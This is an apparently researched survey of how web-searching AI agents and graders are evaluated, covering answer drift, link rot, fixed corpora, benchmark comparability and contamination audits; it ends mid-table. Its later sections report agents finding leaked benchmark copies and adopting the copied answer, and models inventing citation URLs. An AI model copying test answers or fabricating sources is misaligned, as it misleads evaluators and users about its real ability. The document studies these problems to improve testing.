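The study judges an old answer key by searching the live web, so it has the same weaknesses as a web-searching grader. Reviewers checked 105 of the answers found and accepted 89.52% of them. The main text describes this review as a check of whether each answer reflected the evidence the search returned, but the appendix describes it as a check of factual correctness. In the first kind of check, a reviewer would have accepted "China" if the search had returned an old page that named China.

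Even if the review did measure correctness, an error rate of 10.5% is large next to a drift score of 24%. Let *d* be the true share of outdated answers and *e* the share of found answers that are wrong. If a wrong answer never happens to match the stored one, then

measured drift = *d* + *e*(1 − *d*).

With *e* = 0.105, a benchmark with no outdated answers would have a drift score of 10.5%. Natural Questions' score of 24.2% would correspond to a true drift of about 15%, and TriviaQA's 37.1% to about 30%.

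The opposite error can also occur when the search returns the old answer, which matches the stored one and makes the question look unchanged. This is fairly likely because the model's instructions are to accept evidence that is "not the most recent" and to reject old evidence only if it is more than a decade out of date. It is therefore unclear whether the scores are too high or too low overall. The scores also don't distinguish answers that went out of date from answers that were wrong when the benchmark came out. To separate the two, the researchers would have needed to run the same search when the benchmark came out and again later.

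More basically, the BoolQ figure conflicts with other results in the same paper. On 77.8% of BoolQ's time-sensitive questions, GPT-4o-mini's answer matched the answer found. On 17.1%, it matched the answer found but not the stored one, so it matched both on 60.7%. If an answer matches both, the two should also match each other, so at most about 39% of the stored answers can differ from the ones found, but the published score is 63.8%. The results for the other seven models conflict with it in the same way.

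BoolQ's questions are yes/no, so when the stored and found answers differ, any clear reply must match one of them. Counting those cases gives a drift of 26% to 30%, depending on the model. This makes the top of the published range, 24% to 64%, much less reliable than the bottom. The comparison may have treated a stored "true" and a full-sentence answer as different facts.

The finding that answers in popular benchmarks go out of date has better support. *Will It Still Be True Tomorrow?* (Pletenev, Marina and colleagues, 2025) lists examples from six datasets. The Greek Super League went from 18 teams to 14. In TriviaQA's key, the fifth in line to the British throne is Princess Beatrice, but it is now Prince Harry. In another example, the stored answer for where Karin Stoltenberg's husband works is the United Nations, but he has since died.

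The share of questions whose answers may change is less certain. A classifier that Pletenev and colleagues trained labeled 6% of the questions in TriviaQA and 18% of those in Natural Questions as changeable, while *When Benchmarks Age* reported 2.2% and 10.2%. The classifier more often mistook a stable question for a changeable one than the reverse, so its figures are probably somewhat high.

None of this shows how many answers change in a given week or month, which a tester needs to know to choose a grading date. The closest evidence is the twelve classes of Piryani and colleagues, which are a language model's predictions of how soon each answer would change. Graduate students agreed with the model's choice of class 76% of the time. For 1,121 of the 4,031 questions, the expected pace of change also depends on circumstances.

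### Pages that vanish and pages that change

Link rot is easier to measure, because a program can request a page and see whether the server returns an error. For the Pew Research Center study *When Online Content Disappears*, Chapekis, Bestvater and colleagues (2024) checked almost a million pages this way in October 2023, about 91,000 from each year's web archive from 2013 to 2023. A quarter of the pages no longer existed, including 38% of those from 2013, 22% from 2021 and 8% from 2023.

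The 8% figure is most relevant to a grader that works within months of the answer, since most of those pages would have been about half a year old in the archive. But the figures cover different pages from different years, each checked once, so they don't show how a single set of pages disappears over time. For instance, the share of pages that had disappeared was higher for 2019 than for 2017.

For the same study, researchers collected almost five million posts on Twitter, now X, in spring 2023 and looked them up every day until mid-June. About 1% had disappeared within an hour, 3% within a day, 10% within a week and 15% within a month. About 6% of all the posts disappeared and later came back, for example because a private account became public again. A grader that checks a cited post only once may therefore fail a claim that it would have passed a week earlier or later.

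Pages that people cite as sources also disappear. Chapekis and colleagues found that 5% of the outside links on news pages were dead, as were 6% of links on government pages and 11% of the references on Wikipedia. They counted a link as dead only if it returned an error code that clearly meant the page or site no longer worked, so a page that still loaded but had different content counted as working.

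To detect content drift, researchers need a copy of the page from when it was cited. In *Scholarly Context Adrift*, Jones, Van de Sompel and colleagues (2016) looked for archived copies of web pages cited in scholarly papers and found representative ones for about 30% of the references. They then compared the text of those copies with the live pages. According to a blog post, *reference rot is worse than you think* (2016), the text had drifted for 184,065 of 241,091 references, or 76%.

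It also reports that, for about half of the references with archived copies from both before and after the citation, the page had changed significantly between the two copies. This result may matter more for grading, because many pages were probably changing around the time they were cited. Even a short delay between answer and verdict therefore carries some risk that the page has changed.

The 76% measures changes in the text of pages, not the share of citations that no longer support their claims. A company can rewrite its whole home page without changing its chief executive, while replacing "Ingrid Vale" with "Tomas Reke" on Norrland Pumps' site changes only two words but reverses the verdict. Measured drift also varies between collections. *Examining persistence of European open repository infrastructure and its diffusion* (2026) cites a 2017 study of doctoral theses in which 23% of the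 references had link rot and about half had drifted.

### Pages cited by AI systems

Scholars' references may not resemble the pages that AI systems cite. In *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026) tested the URLs in answers from ten models and research agents. Between 5% and 18% of the URLs did not work, depending on the system. Not all of these failures were link rot, because language models also invent URLs.

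To separate the two, the researchers looked up each dead address in the Wayback Machine, a public archive of web pages. If the archive had a copy from any date, they classified the page as having existed and then disappeared. If it had none, they assumed the model had made up the address.

| System | Dead addresses | Page once existed | Probably invented |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's research agent | 10.1% | 6.6% | 3.5% |
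| Gemini 2.5 Pro, research agent | 18.5% | 5.2% | 13.3% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet with search | 8.5% | 5.2% | 3.2% |
| GPT-4o with search | 8.8% | 0% | 8.8% |

None of GPT-4o's dead addresses had an archived copy, which suggests that the agent invented them. Counting them as link rot would make GPT-4o's sources appear to decay faster than Claude's. This method of separating invented addresses from link rot is only approximate, because the archive is incomplete and a real page that it never saved looks invented. The distinction matters for grading because an invented address is the agent's error, while a page that disappeared after the agent read it is not.

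A measurement can also count a page as available when its main content is missing. A web server sends the status code 200 when it delivers a page successfully. In October 2026, Zhang (*When 200 OK Is Not an Answer*, 2026) requested 4,795 pages cited in ExpertQA's AI-written answers. A simple program that didn't run the pages' scripts got status 200 for 52.1% of them, but 23.2% of those responses lacked the page's main content. Some contained a test to keep out bots, some an empty frame that a browser would have filled in, and some an error message. The program could therefore read the main content of only about 40% of the cited pages.

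Measured content drift is 21.9% if every response with status 200 counts as the cited page, but 5.8% if only responses with usable content count. Almost three quarters of the apparent drift was therefore a failure to fetch the page. A web-searching grader can make the same mistake when it opens a citation, finds a bot test instead of the article and concludes that the source doesn't support the claim.

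The 5.8% figure leaves out pages that the program could not read, which may have changed more or less than the rest. The result also depends heavily on which publishers an agent cites, since four scholarly and document sites accounted for two thirds of the block pages and bot tests among the cited sources. Opening pages in a full browser helps, but in Zhang's test it took about twelve times as long, and the browser sometimes failed where the simple program had succeeded.

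Rao and colleagues checked their URLs once, and Zhang compared stored evidence with pages fetched over three days. Neither followed the same citations month by month. *Cited but Not Verified* (2026) calls for studies that do this, because a source available during a test may later disappear, making the result impossible to repeat.

### The same searches three months later

Badshah and colleagues provide one of the few direct measurements of search drift during grading. As part of their work on graders that abstain when unsure, they searched for the same 2,000 questions from TriviaQA and the same number from HotpotQA about three months after the first search. They measured how similar the top three results were:

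overlap = (pages in both lists) ÷ (pages in at least one list).

Two lists of three pages that have two pages in common have an overlap of 2/4 = 0.5. The average overlap was 0.47 for TriviaQA and 0.40 for HotpotQA when the order of the results was ignored, and 0.30 and 0.24 when it was taken into account. So a grader that repeats a search after three months gets substantially different evidence, even with the same question and search tool.

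The researchers then had the grader, Qwen3-8B, judge its own earlier answers again using the new results. They kept the abstention cutoffs they had set using the old results. The table shows the share of returned verdicts that were wrong and, in brackets, the share of answers that received a verdict.

| Maximum error rate | TriviaQA, first search | TriviaQA, later search | HotpotQA, first search | HotpotQA, later search |
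|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 8% (63%) | 9% (68%) | 5% (4%) | 3% (2%) |
| 15% | 14% (91%) | 13% (94%) | 13% (49%) | 13% (49%) |
| 20% | 16% (100%) | 15% (100%) | 18% (74%) | 18% (72%) |
| 25% | 16% (100%) | 15% (100%) | 23% (96%) | 23% (96%) |

The error rate stayed within every limit. Badshah and colleagues conclude that the search returned different pages of similar quality. This is reassuring for stable facts, because many pages give the same correct answer and it hardly matters which three the grader sees.

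Time-sensitive questions are different, and these datasets contain few of them. Pletenev and colleagues put the share of questions whose answers can change at 6% for TriviaQA and 10% for HotpotQA. Suppose that the answers to 10% of the 2,000 HotpotQA questions can change, and that one in twenty of those, or ten answers, did change during the three months. If the grader got all ten wrong, its error rate before any abstentions would rise by half a percentage point, too little to notice in the table.

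The labels would also hide the problem because they depend on the datasets' stored answers, which are years old. If a fact changed between the two searches, the grader would score better on this test by missing the change.

Individual verdicts can also change while the error rate stays the same. Suppose the grader returns 1,000 verdicts on each date and gets 180 wrong both times. It may have gotten the same 180 wrong, so that no verdict changed, or it may have corrected all 180 and made 180 new errors, so that 360 changed. Badshah and colleagues report the totals but not the number of changed verdicts, so their results are consistent with either extreme or anything in between.

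The changes may cancel out in a single average score. But they matter to a developer who reads the failed answers to find out what to fix, or who uses individual verdicts to train a model. They can also distort a comparison between two systems if the new errors mostly affect one of them.

A stronger test would use time-sensitive questions with labels that are correct as of a stated date, and would count verdicts that went from right to wrong separately from those that went from wrong to right. It would also have the grader judge the old search results a second time. Pavlíček and colleagues found that some verdicts change even on identical input, and a tester might otherwise attribute those changes to the search.

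### Renewing the questions or the answers

If stored answers go out of date, a benchmark's maintainers can update them or write new questions. FreshQA's maintainers revise the answers to its 600 questions as the facts change. RealTime QA, another early benchmark, instead uses new questions from the quizzes that news websites publish.

Both depend on people to write or check the items, which limits their size and how often they can change. RealTime QA has only about ten questions per release (Zhang, McKeown and Muresan, 2026, *LIVENEWSBENCH*). If an agent gets half of them right, the margin of error is about 30 percentage points either way.

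A good score on FreshQA doesn't show that an agent can search. The questions stay the same and many of the answers change slowly, so a model can learn them in training. Without internet access, Gemini 3 Pro answered 74.3% of the questions correctly, including 46.8% of the fast-changing ones.

LiveNewsBench replaces its questions every three months and uses language models for most of the work. The program takes major events from Wikipedia's list of current events and collects news articles published between 3 days before and 11 days after each one. GPT-5.1 writes a question and answer that require several of the articles, then answers the question again independently, and the program keeps the question only if the two answers agree. After another automatic check, a person reviews the questions until 200 have passed, rejecting about 15%. The first release cost about $700 to build and covered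 events from May to December 2025, with November and December reserved for the test.

The seven leading models in the comparison with FreshQA got between 10% and 21.5% of the reviewed questions right without internet access. The best system with search got 90% right.

LiveNewsBench does not track how answers change, because its instructions exclude any question whose answer may change later. It could include "Who took over from Ingrid Vale at Norrland Pumps on March 9?", since the answer will always be Tomas Reke, but not "Who is the chief executive of Norrland Pumps?" The benchmark therefore tests whether an agent can find recent news, but not whether it notices that an older answer is no longer true. Zhang and colleagues are working on an extension for questions whose answers may change.

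Renewing the questions also makes scores from different dates hard to compare. If one agent scores 74% on the January release and another 80% on the April release, the second may be better, or the April questions may be easier, or the news in that period may have received more coverage. The gap could also be due to chance, since two equally good agents could easily differ by up to 9 points on equally hard releases of 200 questions each.

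A model's score can depend on which questions are used, even within one release of a benchmark. On LiveNewsBench, Gemini 3 Pro scored 65.6% on the full test set of 340 questions and 60.5% on the reviewed subset of 200.

FreshQA updates its answers but keeps the wording of its questions the same, so a question's difficulty can change over time. A question about who holds an office is easy when the same person has held it for years, but much harder in the week after a change, when most pages still show the old name. An agent's score could fall between January and April just because more of the facts had recently changed.

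The usual way around this is to run every agent on the same release within a few days. To compare a new agent with last year's, the tester has to run the old one again on the new questions, if it is still available. (A fixed corpus would keep the questions and the evidence the same, but then the test would no longer cover the live web.)

Maintainers could also keep old answers instead of overwriting them, and record the dates between which each one was true. A tester could then regrade a saved run from January against the answers that were true then. This takes more work than replacing an answer, because someone has to find out when the fact changed.

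## Benchmarks that replace the live web with a fixed corpus

Benchmarks with a fixed corpus don't cover the live web, but their scores stay comparable over time. A few benchmarks have both live and fixed versions, or compare the two directly, which helps show how much is lost by fixing the corpus.

### BrowseComp with and without the live web

BrowseComp, which OpenAI released in 2025, contains 1,266 questions whose short answers are deliberately hard to find. A question may describe a publication only by its broad themes, a rough date and a few facts about its authors' careers.

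Chen and colleagues kept the questions and stored answers but replaced the web with a corpus, BrowseComp-Plus. To build it, they gave OpenAI's o3 model each question and its answer and asked for web pages that supported each clue. o3 returned nothing usable for 124 questions, and for another 137 the researchers couldn't download all of the pages. Fourteen university students then spent more than 400 hours checking the other 1,005 questions. They had to mark the passage that supported each clue and decide whether the documents together were enough to answer the question. If not, they searched for at least 20 minutes before giving up. This left 830 questions.

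To make the search difficult, the researchers added distractors, which are pages that looked relevant but didn't contain the evidence. GPT-4o split each question into about seven simpler ones, and a Google search for each supplied up to 100 pages. The corpus has 100,195 documents. On average, each question has 6.1 documents with evidence, 2.9 of which contain the answer itself, and about 76 distractors.

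Agents search the corpus through a *retriever*, a program that selects the documents that best match a query. Chen and colleagues compared BM25, an older retriever that matches words, with Qwen3-Embedding-8B, which uses a language model to match texts by meaning. The table gives the share of questions each agent answered correctly.

| Agent | No search | BM25 | Qwen3-Embedding-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
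| GPT-5 | 26.2% | 55.9% | 70.1% |
| o3 | 19.5% | 49.3% | 63.5% |
| Opus 4 | 2.4% | 15.5% | 36.1% |
| GPT-4.1 | 3.9% | 14.6% | 35.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7.5% | 19.0% | 28.7% |

Chen and colleagues first published the scores for the two retrievers in August 2025 and repeated them in the version for the 2026 ACL conference. Much stronger agents have appeared since, so the table is more useful as evidence about search than as a ranking of agents.

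Replacing BM25 with a better retriever, and changing nothing else, raised GPT-5's score by 14 points, although the model made slightly fewer searches (21.7 per question instead of 23.2). GPT-5 beats o3 by 6.6 points when both use the same retriever, whichever one it is. But if GPT-5 had used BM25 and o3 the better retriever, o3 would have come out 7.6 points ahead. The same reversal can happen when two developers test their agents with different search services, and readers can't tell from the scores alone how much of the gap comes from the model.

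Giving both agents the same search tool removes that problem, but their ranking may still depend on which tool the tester chooses. Gemini 2.5 Pro beats GPT-4.1 by 4.5 points with BM25 but loses by 6.8 points with Qwen3-Embedding-8B. With 830 questions, neither gap is likely to be due to chance.

Other search settings matter about as much. In the main test, an agent received only the first 512 tokens of each document, or roughly 400 words. GPT-4.1's score rose from 35.4% to 43.6% when it could open whole documents, and to 47.1% when a second model instead reordered the top 20 results. When GPT-4.1 received all the evidence documents directly, it answered 93.5% of the questions correctly, so most of its failures in the main test probably happened because it hadn't received the right text.

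All of this applies to web-searching graders too, as SAGE's varying agreement with people across search services showed.

The size of the retriever effect also depends on the corpus. Chen and colleagues added almost 9.7 million general web documents and retested two weaker agents. They concluded that the larger corpus doesn't change the ranking of retrievers and agents, but the advantage of Qwen3-Embedding-8B over BM25 fell from 6.9 points to 1.7 for Qwen3-32B, and from 6.5 to 3.6 for Search-R1. GPT-5's 14-point gain from a better retriever might therefore be a poor guide to its gain on a corpus the size of the web.

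A fixed corpus can't remove what a model learned in training, either. GPT-5 answered 26.2% of these supposedly obscure questions without searching, and Chen and colleagues suspect that it and o3 saw BrowseComp during training. (Live searches add the risk of search-time contamination.)

### A small web for each report

*DR3-Eval* (Xie, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) uses fixed corpora to test research reports instead of short answers. Volunteers supplied files from their own work or study, including PDFs, images, spreadsheets and videos. In each of the 100 tasks, an agent has to combine such files with evidence from a small corpus made for that task alone.

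To build a corpus, the researchers had Gemini 2.5 Pro suggest search terms, some meant to lead to the solution and others to irrelevant pages. They collected up to 100 web results for each term and sorted them into pages with the necessary evidence, irrelevant pages, and misleading pages that were outdated, one-sided or inaccurate. They wrote the task only after this sorting, so that the evidence would support one definite answer. They discarded 180 of 280 candidate tasks, mostly because the tasks had several plausible interpretations or no unique solution.

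Every corpus comes in five sizes, from 32,000 to 512,000 tokens, and the largest has 465 pages on average. All sizes contain the same necessary evidence, so the larger ones add only distracting pages. Claude Sonnet 4, the best model in the test, cited 64.7% of the necessary documents at 64,000 tokens and 48.5% at 512,000. The share of its claims supported by their cited sources fell much less, from 87.0% to 82.1%.

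The researchers also let two models search the live web for some of the English tasks, which is the most direct comparison available. GPT-5.1 did most of the grading in both settings. The table shows three of the six measures and the average of all six.

| Measure | Qwen3-235B, fixed | Qwen3-235B, live | Gemini 2.5 Pro, fixed | Gemini 2.5 Pro, live |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all six | 48.3 | 48.0 | 57.1 | 57.8 |
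| Expected web findings in the report | 33.2 | 38.5 | 40.4 | 41.9 |
| Necessary documents cited | 36.3 | 28.0 | 50.4 | 49.0 |
| Claims supported by their source | 59.0 | 60.3 | 76.3 | 75.9 |

Xie and colleagues conclude that the fixed corpus is a reliable substitute for live search, and the averages are almost the same. They also call the citation measure especially consistent, but this is true only of Gemini. Qwen's citation score fell by 8.3 points, the largest change in any of the six measures.

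Meanwhile, Qwen's reports contained more of the expected findings than before, possibly because it found the same facts on other pages. The citation measure gives credit only for documents on the researchers' list, so equally good pages from elsewhere on the web get none. If so, the averages match partly because real differences canceled out. The comparison covers only two models, so I wouldn't rely on it for an agent that searches very differently.

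### A library with a date limit

*ScholarGym* (Shen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) fixes more of the environment. It has a corpus of 570,000 papers in computer science, physics and mathematics, and 2,536 research questions, each with a list of relevant papers. The same query always returns the same papers in the same order. Each question also has an as-of date that keeps later papers out of the results.

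If a question from one of their sources had no date, the researchers set its cutoff to the publication date of the newest paper on its list of correct answers. This prevents temporal leakage, but it puts a correct paper at the end of the permitted period, which an agent could exploit.

In results from February 2026 on 200 of the questions, Gemini 3 Pro found 95.0% of the listed papers, but only 19.9% of the papers it selected were on the list. GPT-5.2 found 83.7% of the listed papers, and 30.5% of its selections were on the list. A question has only about two listed papers on average, so some of the selections counted as wrong may be relevant papers that nobody listed.

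Because the corpus and the lists are fixed, the researchers can see whether an agent failed to find a paper or found it and then discarded it. Gemini's searches returned 95.8% of the listed papers, and it discarded hardly any of them. The much smaller Qwen3-8B, with extended thinking turned on, retrieved 58.0% but kept only 45.8%, discarding about a fifth of what it found. Testers can rarely make this distinction on the live web, since no one has a complete list of the relevant pages.

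The choice of retriever again affected the comparison, changing how much extended thinking appeared to help. Extended thinking raised Qwen3-8B's F1 score, which combines the two shares, from 0.231 to 0.293 with BM25, but only from 0.281 to 0.293 with a retriever that matches text by meaning.

### Agents that act on real websites

For agents that do things on websites, the live approach has been more common. WebVoyager, from 2024, has 643 tasks on 15 real websites, including Amazon, GitHub and Google Flights. Online-Mind2Web, a later benchmark, also tests agents on live websites.

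*Emergence WebVoyager* audited all 643 WebVoyager tasks and compared how developers had used them. The published success rates turn out to come from rather different tests:

| System | Tasks | Who judged success | Reported success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-E | 643 | One person per task | 73.2% |
| Skyvern 2.0 | 635 | Automatic grader | 85.8% |
| Browser Use | 588 | Automatic grader, with people rechecking tasks it did not pass | 89% |
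| Project Mariner | Unknown number removed | Majority of three people | 83.5% |
| OpenAI's Operator | Unknown number removed | Not stated | 87% |

Browser Use excluded 55 tasks as "impossible", but according to the audit, many were only difficult. If it had failed all 55, its score on the full set would have been about 81%. People also rechecked the failures and unclear cases but not the passes, so the recheck could only raise the score. The effect could be large, since automatic grades for WebVoyager differ from people's on 20–40% of tasks.

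Skyvern made some tasks easier. One original task requires a five-star chocolate chip cookie recipe, but Skyvern accepted 4.5 stars, which can save the agent from going through several pages of search results. Agent-E counted CAPTCHAs, which are tests to keep out bots, as failures, while most of the others didn't report how they handled them.

The original tasks add to the confusion. More than 75 contain fixed dates that have since passed, so testers substitute their own. A date eight months away may require many more clicks through a calendar than one next week. Some tasks, such as finding a locksmith that is open now, depend on the time of day. Others tell the agent to "book" a hotel when it is only meant to find one.

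The revised test has 535 tasks. Each names the website the agent must use, and a program fills in dates a set number of days ahead. A person may solve a CAPTCHA for the agent, and the agent may retry after an outage but not after its own mistake. Two people review every result against written criteria, and agreed 95.9% of the time.

Under these rules, Operator succeeded on 68.6% of the tasks, compared with the 87% OpenAI had reported. It completed every task on Apple's site but only 35% of those on Booking.com. The 18-point gap doesn't measure the effect of the scoring rules alone, because the revised test also replaced easy tasks with harder ones and banned detours through other websites. To isolate that effect, someone would have to grade the same recorded runs under both sets of rules. Those recordings would also be useful because Emergence AI, which revised the test, develops Agent-E,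 a competitor of Operator.

### The same site in six versions

Ishmam and Marino wrote 231 goals for their replica sites (an encyclopedia, a news site and a shop) and ran each goal on all six versions, for 1,386 tasks. The content and the correct outcome stay the same across versions, so any difference in results comes from the design.

People succeeded about 97% of the time. A small model, Qwen-3 VL 8B, completed between 2.6% and 21.4% of tasks, depending on the version of the website, when it worked from screenshots with the clickable elements marked. It did better and varied less when it read the page's code, completing between 20.4% and 27.8%. Old pages may look strange to a model trained on modern ones, but their code is often simple.

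The more worrying result concerns training. Ishmam and Marino trained another small model, Qwen-3 4B, on the oldest version only:

| Success rate of Qwen-3 4B | Version 1 (oldest) | Version 2 | Version 3 | Version 4 | Version 5 | Version 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 22.0% | 18.4% | 19.4% | 20.7% | 18.8% | 23.0% |
| Trained on version 1 | 23.0% | 19.1% | 16.5% | 15.2% | 9.7% | 12.9% |
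| Trained on versions 1–5 | 31.7% | 30.4% | 31.7% | 31.3% | 31.0% | 29.7% |

A tester with a frozen copy of version 1 would have concluded that the training helped slightly, but on version 5 the same training cut the success rate almost in half. Training on five versions carried over well to the sixth, which the model had not seen.

These are small models with low success rates, and the strongest agents may handle a redesign much better. The sites also change only in how they look and work. An agent that finds the right page in every version could still take a wrong answer from an outdated page, such as one that names last year's chief executive.

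### The case for testing on the live web

The most obvious gap in a frozen corpus is anything published after it was saved. If Tomas Reke replaces Ingrid Vale as chief executive of Norrland Pumps after March 1, a corpus saved that day will still name Vale, and a grader that uses it can't check a report on Reke's first week. Checking claims about recent events may require a live search.

A corpus also leaves out whatever its builders could not save. Chen and colleagues dropped questions when they couldn't download a page, and another 42 that required distances from Google Maps. Their corpus is text only, without interactive pages, video or PDFs that the software failed to convert. Agents on the live web have to deal with all of these, as well as sites that block them. Replica sites have a similar gap. *Emergence WebVoyager* lists date pickers, endless scrolling, pop-ups and content embedded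 from other sites as common obstacles that simulated sites often lack.

A corpus built around known answers may make the search too easy. The 830 BrowseComp-Plus questions have about 5,000 evidence documents, which make up as much as a twentieth of the corpus. On the web, the proportion is practically zero. GPT-5 scored 59.9% with Google's search service, about 10 points lower than with the better retriever on the fixed corpus but 4 points higher than with BM25. The 10-point gap is consistent with the corpus being easier to search, but the search tools also differ, so it isn't proof.

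The builders' choice of evidence can also affect agents' scores. Chen and colleagues warn that their corpus may contain useful documents that aren't labeled as evidence. An agent that cites one gets no credit for the citation, though its score for correct answers is unaffected because that depends on the stored answer. The corpus may also favor o3, which proposed the first set of evidence pages and was later among the agents tested, because it may contain more of the kind of page o3 tends to find. The students replaced many of these pages, which should reduce any such bias.

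Missing pages are a bigger problem for a grader than missing labels, because the grader can fail a correct claim when the page that supports it isn't in the corpus. No corpus can cover every claim that might appear in a long report.

### Running the agents close together

Testers who use the live web can get some of the benefits of a fixed corpus. The simplest way is to run all agents within a short period, so that they search nearly the same web.

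*When Search Agents Should Ask* (Tao, Deng and colleagues, 2026) recommends replacing the live web with a fixed corpus for DiscoBench, a test with 211 mostly Chinese questions. Parts of each question are deliberately vague or wrong, and the agent can ask a simulated user for clarification. All agents search through Tavily, which doesn't disclose its index or ranking method, so a change in the search results may come from Tavily or from the web. The stored answers are facts that should not change, so such changes affect how easily an agent finds an answer, not which answer is right.

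The researchers therefore advise reading a score as an average over the states of Tavily that an agent might have encountered. This matters when scores are close. When given no hint that questions might be ambiguous, Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro scored 43.1%, Gemini 3.1 Pro 40.8% and Claude Opus 4.7 39.8%. The gap between first and second is about five questions, which a few lucky search results could explain.

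Testing every agent within a short period is difficult. In the DiscoBench tests, the providers of Claude, Gemini and GPT-5.4 allowed only five runs at a time, whereas most of the other models could do 300. Tao and colleagues say that this affects how long the test takes but not whether answers are correct. With a live search service, though, a longer test gives the search results more time to change. Putting each question to every agent before moving on to the next would be safer, because any changes would then affect all the agents equally.

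### Saving searches and replaying them

Tao and colleagues suggest saving the search service's raw responses and publishing them with the agents' outputs. Another team can then compare a later agent with the original ones by replaying those responses instead of searching again.

A search log has results only for queries that someone has already made, but agents and graders write their own queries. Suppose a grader makes three searches per answer and repeats the exact wording of each logged query 90% of the time. If the queries vary independently, the log covers all three searches for only about 73% of answers. A new agent's queries would probably match the log far less often.

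The tester has to decide in advance how to handle a query that isn't in the log. Returning nothing penalizes agents that phrase their searches differently from earlier agents. Searching the live web mixes results from two dates in one run. The tester could also pool all the pages that earlier agents received and search within the pool, but this is a fixed corpus with the weaknesses already described. The pool would at least include pages that several agents found on their own, not just pages that one model found by starting from the answer.

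### Keeping the pages behind each verdict

Saving only the search results is often not enough, because a verdict may depend on a page that the agent or grader opened. *LongSearchEval* (Liu, Li and Tan, 2026) kept complete records of 1,600 runs, from 16 models on 100 tasks. Each record contains the model's written reasoning, every search and page request, the text returned and any failures, in their original order. Collecting the runs took 1,037 hours of computing time, and grading them took another 318.

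Their grader lists the task's requirements, divides the agent's response into separate answers and opens only the pages the agent cited for each. It has no answer key and does no searching. An answer is correct if the cited pages support everything the task requires of it. If every cited page fails to load because of a timeout, a block or a similar problem, the answer is "unverifiable". Any other answer is incorrect, including one with an invented citation.

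Let *N* be the number of answers that the task requires, *C* the number of correct ones and *U* the number that are unverifiable. Liu and colleagues calculate two scores:

answer score = (the smaller of *C* and *N*) ÷ *N*

upper score = (the smaller of *C* + *U* and *N*) ÷ *N*.

If a task requires five answers and the grader finds three correct, one unverifiable and two incorrect, the score is 60% without the unverifiable answer and 80% with it. Reporting both scores shows how much of the result depends on pages that wouldn't load. People agreed with 94.5% of the grader's verdicts on 946 answers.

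The grader writes a new list of requirements for every run, so one agent could face a slightly stricter list than another on the same task, even though the grader isn't shown which model it is grading. Saving one list per task and using it for every run would avoid this.

A grader that opens only the cited pages avoids the effects of changing search results, but the pages themselves can still change. If an agent cites Norrland's website and the grader opens it only after Reke has taken over, the text saved during the agent's run can show that the agent reported its source correctly. A tester should therefore keep separate copies of the pages the agent read and the pages the grader read, each with its address, the time it was opened and the text as the program received it.

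### Scoring old evidence and searching again

With saved evidence, a tester can repeat part of an evaluation and leave the rest alone. Which part matters, because a changed verdict has different possible causes in each case:

| What the tester repeats | What stays the same | What can change the verdict |
|---|---|---|
| The judgement | The agent's answer and the grader's saved evidence | The grading model, its instructions or chance |
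| The grader's search and judgement | The agent's answer | All of these, plus the queries, search results, pages and facts |
| The whole test | The questions | All of these, plus the agent's own search and answer |

If a paper reports only that the grading was repeated, a reader can't tell whether the second round used identical input or a new search. Verdicts will nearly always look more stable with identical input, but even then about 68 in 1,000 would change at the rate Pavlíček and colleagues found. If a new search changed 100 in 1,000, it would be wrong to attribute all of those changes to the web.

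Re-scoring is the right way to compare two grading models, because both read the same pages. It also takes few resources, so it can be repeated several times to estimate how much of the variation is chance. But it can't correct a bad search. If the saved pages are out of date, every re-scoring may repeat the same false fail. Only a new search could find the missing evidence, and it would have to look for evidence about the as-of date rather than the day it runs.

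## Audits that found test answers and later information in search results

Testers can use the logs of a finished test to repeat the grading and to see what the agent found while answering each question. Researchers who read such logs have found two problems that can't be seen from the scores. One is search-time contamination, where the search results include material from the test itself, and the other is temporal leakage, where they include information from after the question's cutoff date. In either case, an agent can score well without the ability the test is supposed to measure.

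### Copies of the test on Hugging Face

The term "search-time contamination" comes from *Search-Time Data Contamination*, an audit by the company Scale AI (Han, Mankikar and colleagues, 2025). The researchers ran three of Perplexity's search agents on three benchmarks: Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), with 2,500 very hard questions from experts; SimpleQA, with short factual questions; and GPQA, with graduate-level science questions. They logged every source the agents retrieved. A program flagged a question if any source was on Hugging Face, a site for sharing datasets, and had the benchmark's name in its address.

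The audit flagged about 3.4% of the HLE questions, about 1% of the SimpleQA questions and between 1.9% and 4.2% of the GPQA questions, depending on the agent. The paper summarizes these rates as approximately 3%, which fits HLE best. The rate across all three benchmarks is 2.1%.

A flag means that a copy was among the sources, but not necessarily that the agent used it. In some logs, however, the agent compares its own answer with the one in the copy and chooses the copy's. The check misses copies on other sites or under other names. For HLE, it looks for the letters "hle", so it can also match words such as "athlete".

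On HLE, Sonar Deep Research was about 20 points more accurate on the flagged questions than on the rest. That doesn't prove copying, because the flagged questions might be easier. Han and colleagues reran the flagged questions with Hugging Face blocked and the rest of the web available, and accuracy fell by about 15%. Question difficulty can't explain the drop, because the questions and agents were the same. An agent that had found its answers by ordinary research on other sites should have lost little accuracy.

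The effect on a whole benchmark is much smaller. If the 15% is in percentage points, the copies raised scores on HLE by about half a point. NIST, the US standards institute, cites the 15% without mentioning that it applies only to the flagged questions, which makes the effect seem almost thirty times larger.

A wider experiment used all the questions and changed what the agents could search. With normal search, Sonar Deep Research scored roughly three times as high on HLE as with no search. Blocking Hugging Face removed only a small part of that gain, so most of it came from other sites. Much of the remaining gain was probably from ordinary research, but papers and blogs also reprint test questions. Limiting the search to pages from before the benchmark's release lowered the scores further. This drop is consistent with leaks on newer pages, but the limit also removes legitimate new sources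 and relies on page dates that may be missing.

Blocking one site is not enough. HLE and GPQA required users to request access on Hugging Face, but other users had uploaded open copies. Some of those users had removed the *canary string*, a marker that helps developers keep a test out of their training data. Han and colleagues recommend using several filters and also searching the logs for the exact wording of the questions.

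### Finding an answer and benefiting from it

The agents from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI almost never retrieved a Hugging Face page in this audit, possibly because their tools couldn't read the site's dataset previews. But they could still find copies on other sites. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, checked 100 medical exam questions from MedQA and found that Google's Gemini Deep Research had opened pages containing both the question and its answer for 60 of them. It scored 99% with web search and 97% without, so the leaks can't have helped much.

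The main experiment ran Tongyi DeepResearch, an agent with open logs, on six medical benchmarks. Search results were sorted into three groups: those that merely link to a dataset or exam site, pages that contain only the question, and pages that contain both the question and the answer. The table counts only the last group.

| Benchmark | Questions | Agent found question and answer | Score without search | Score with search |
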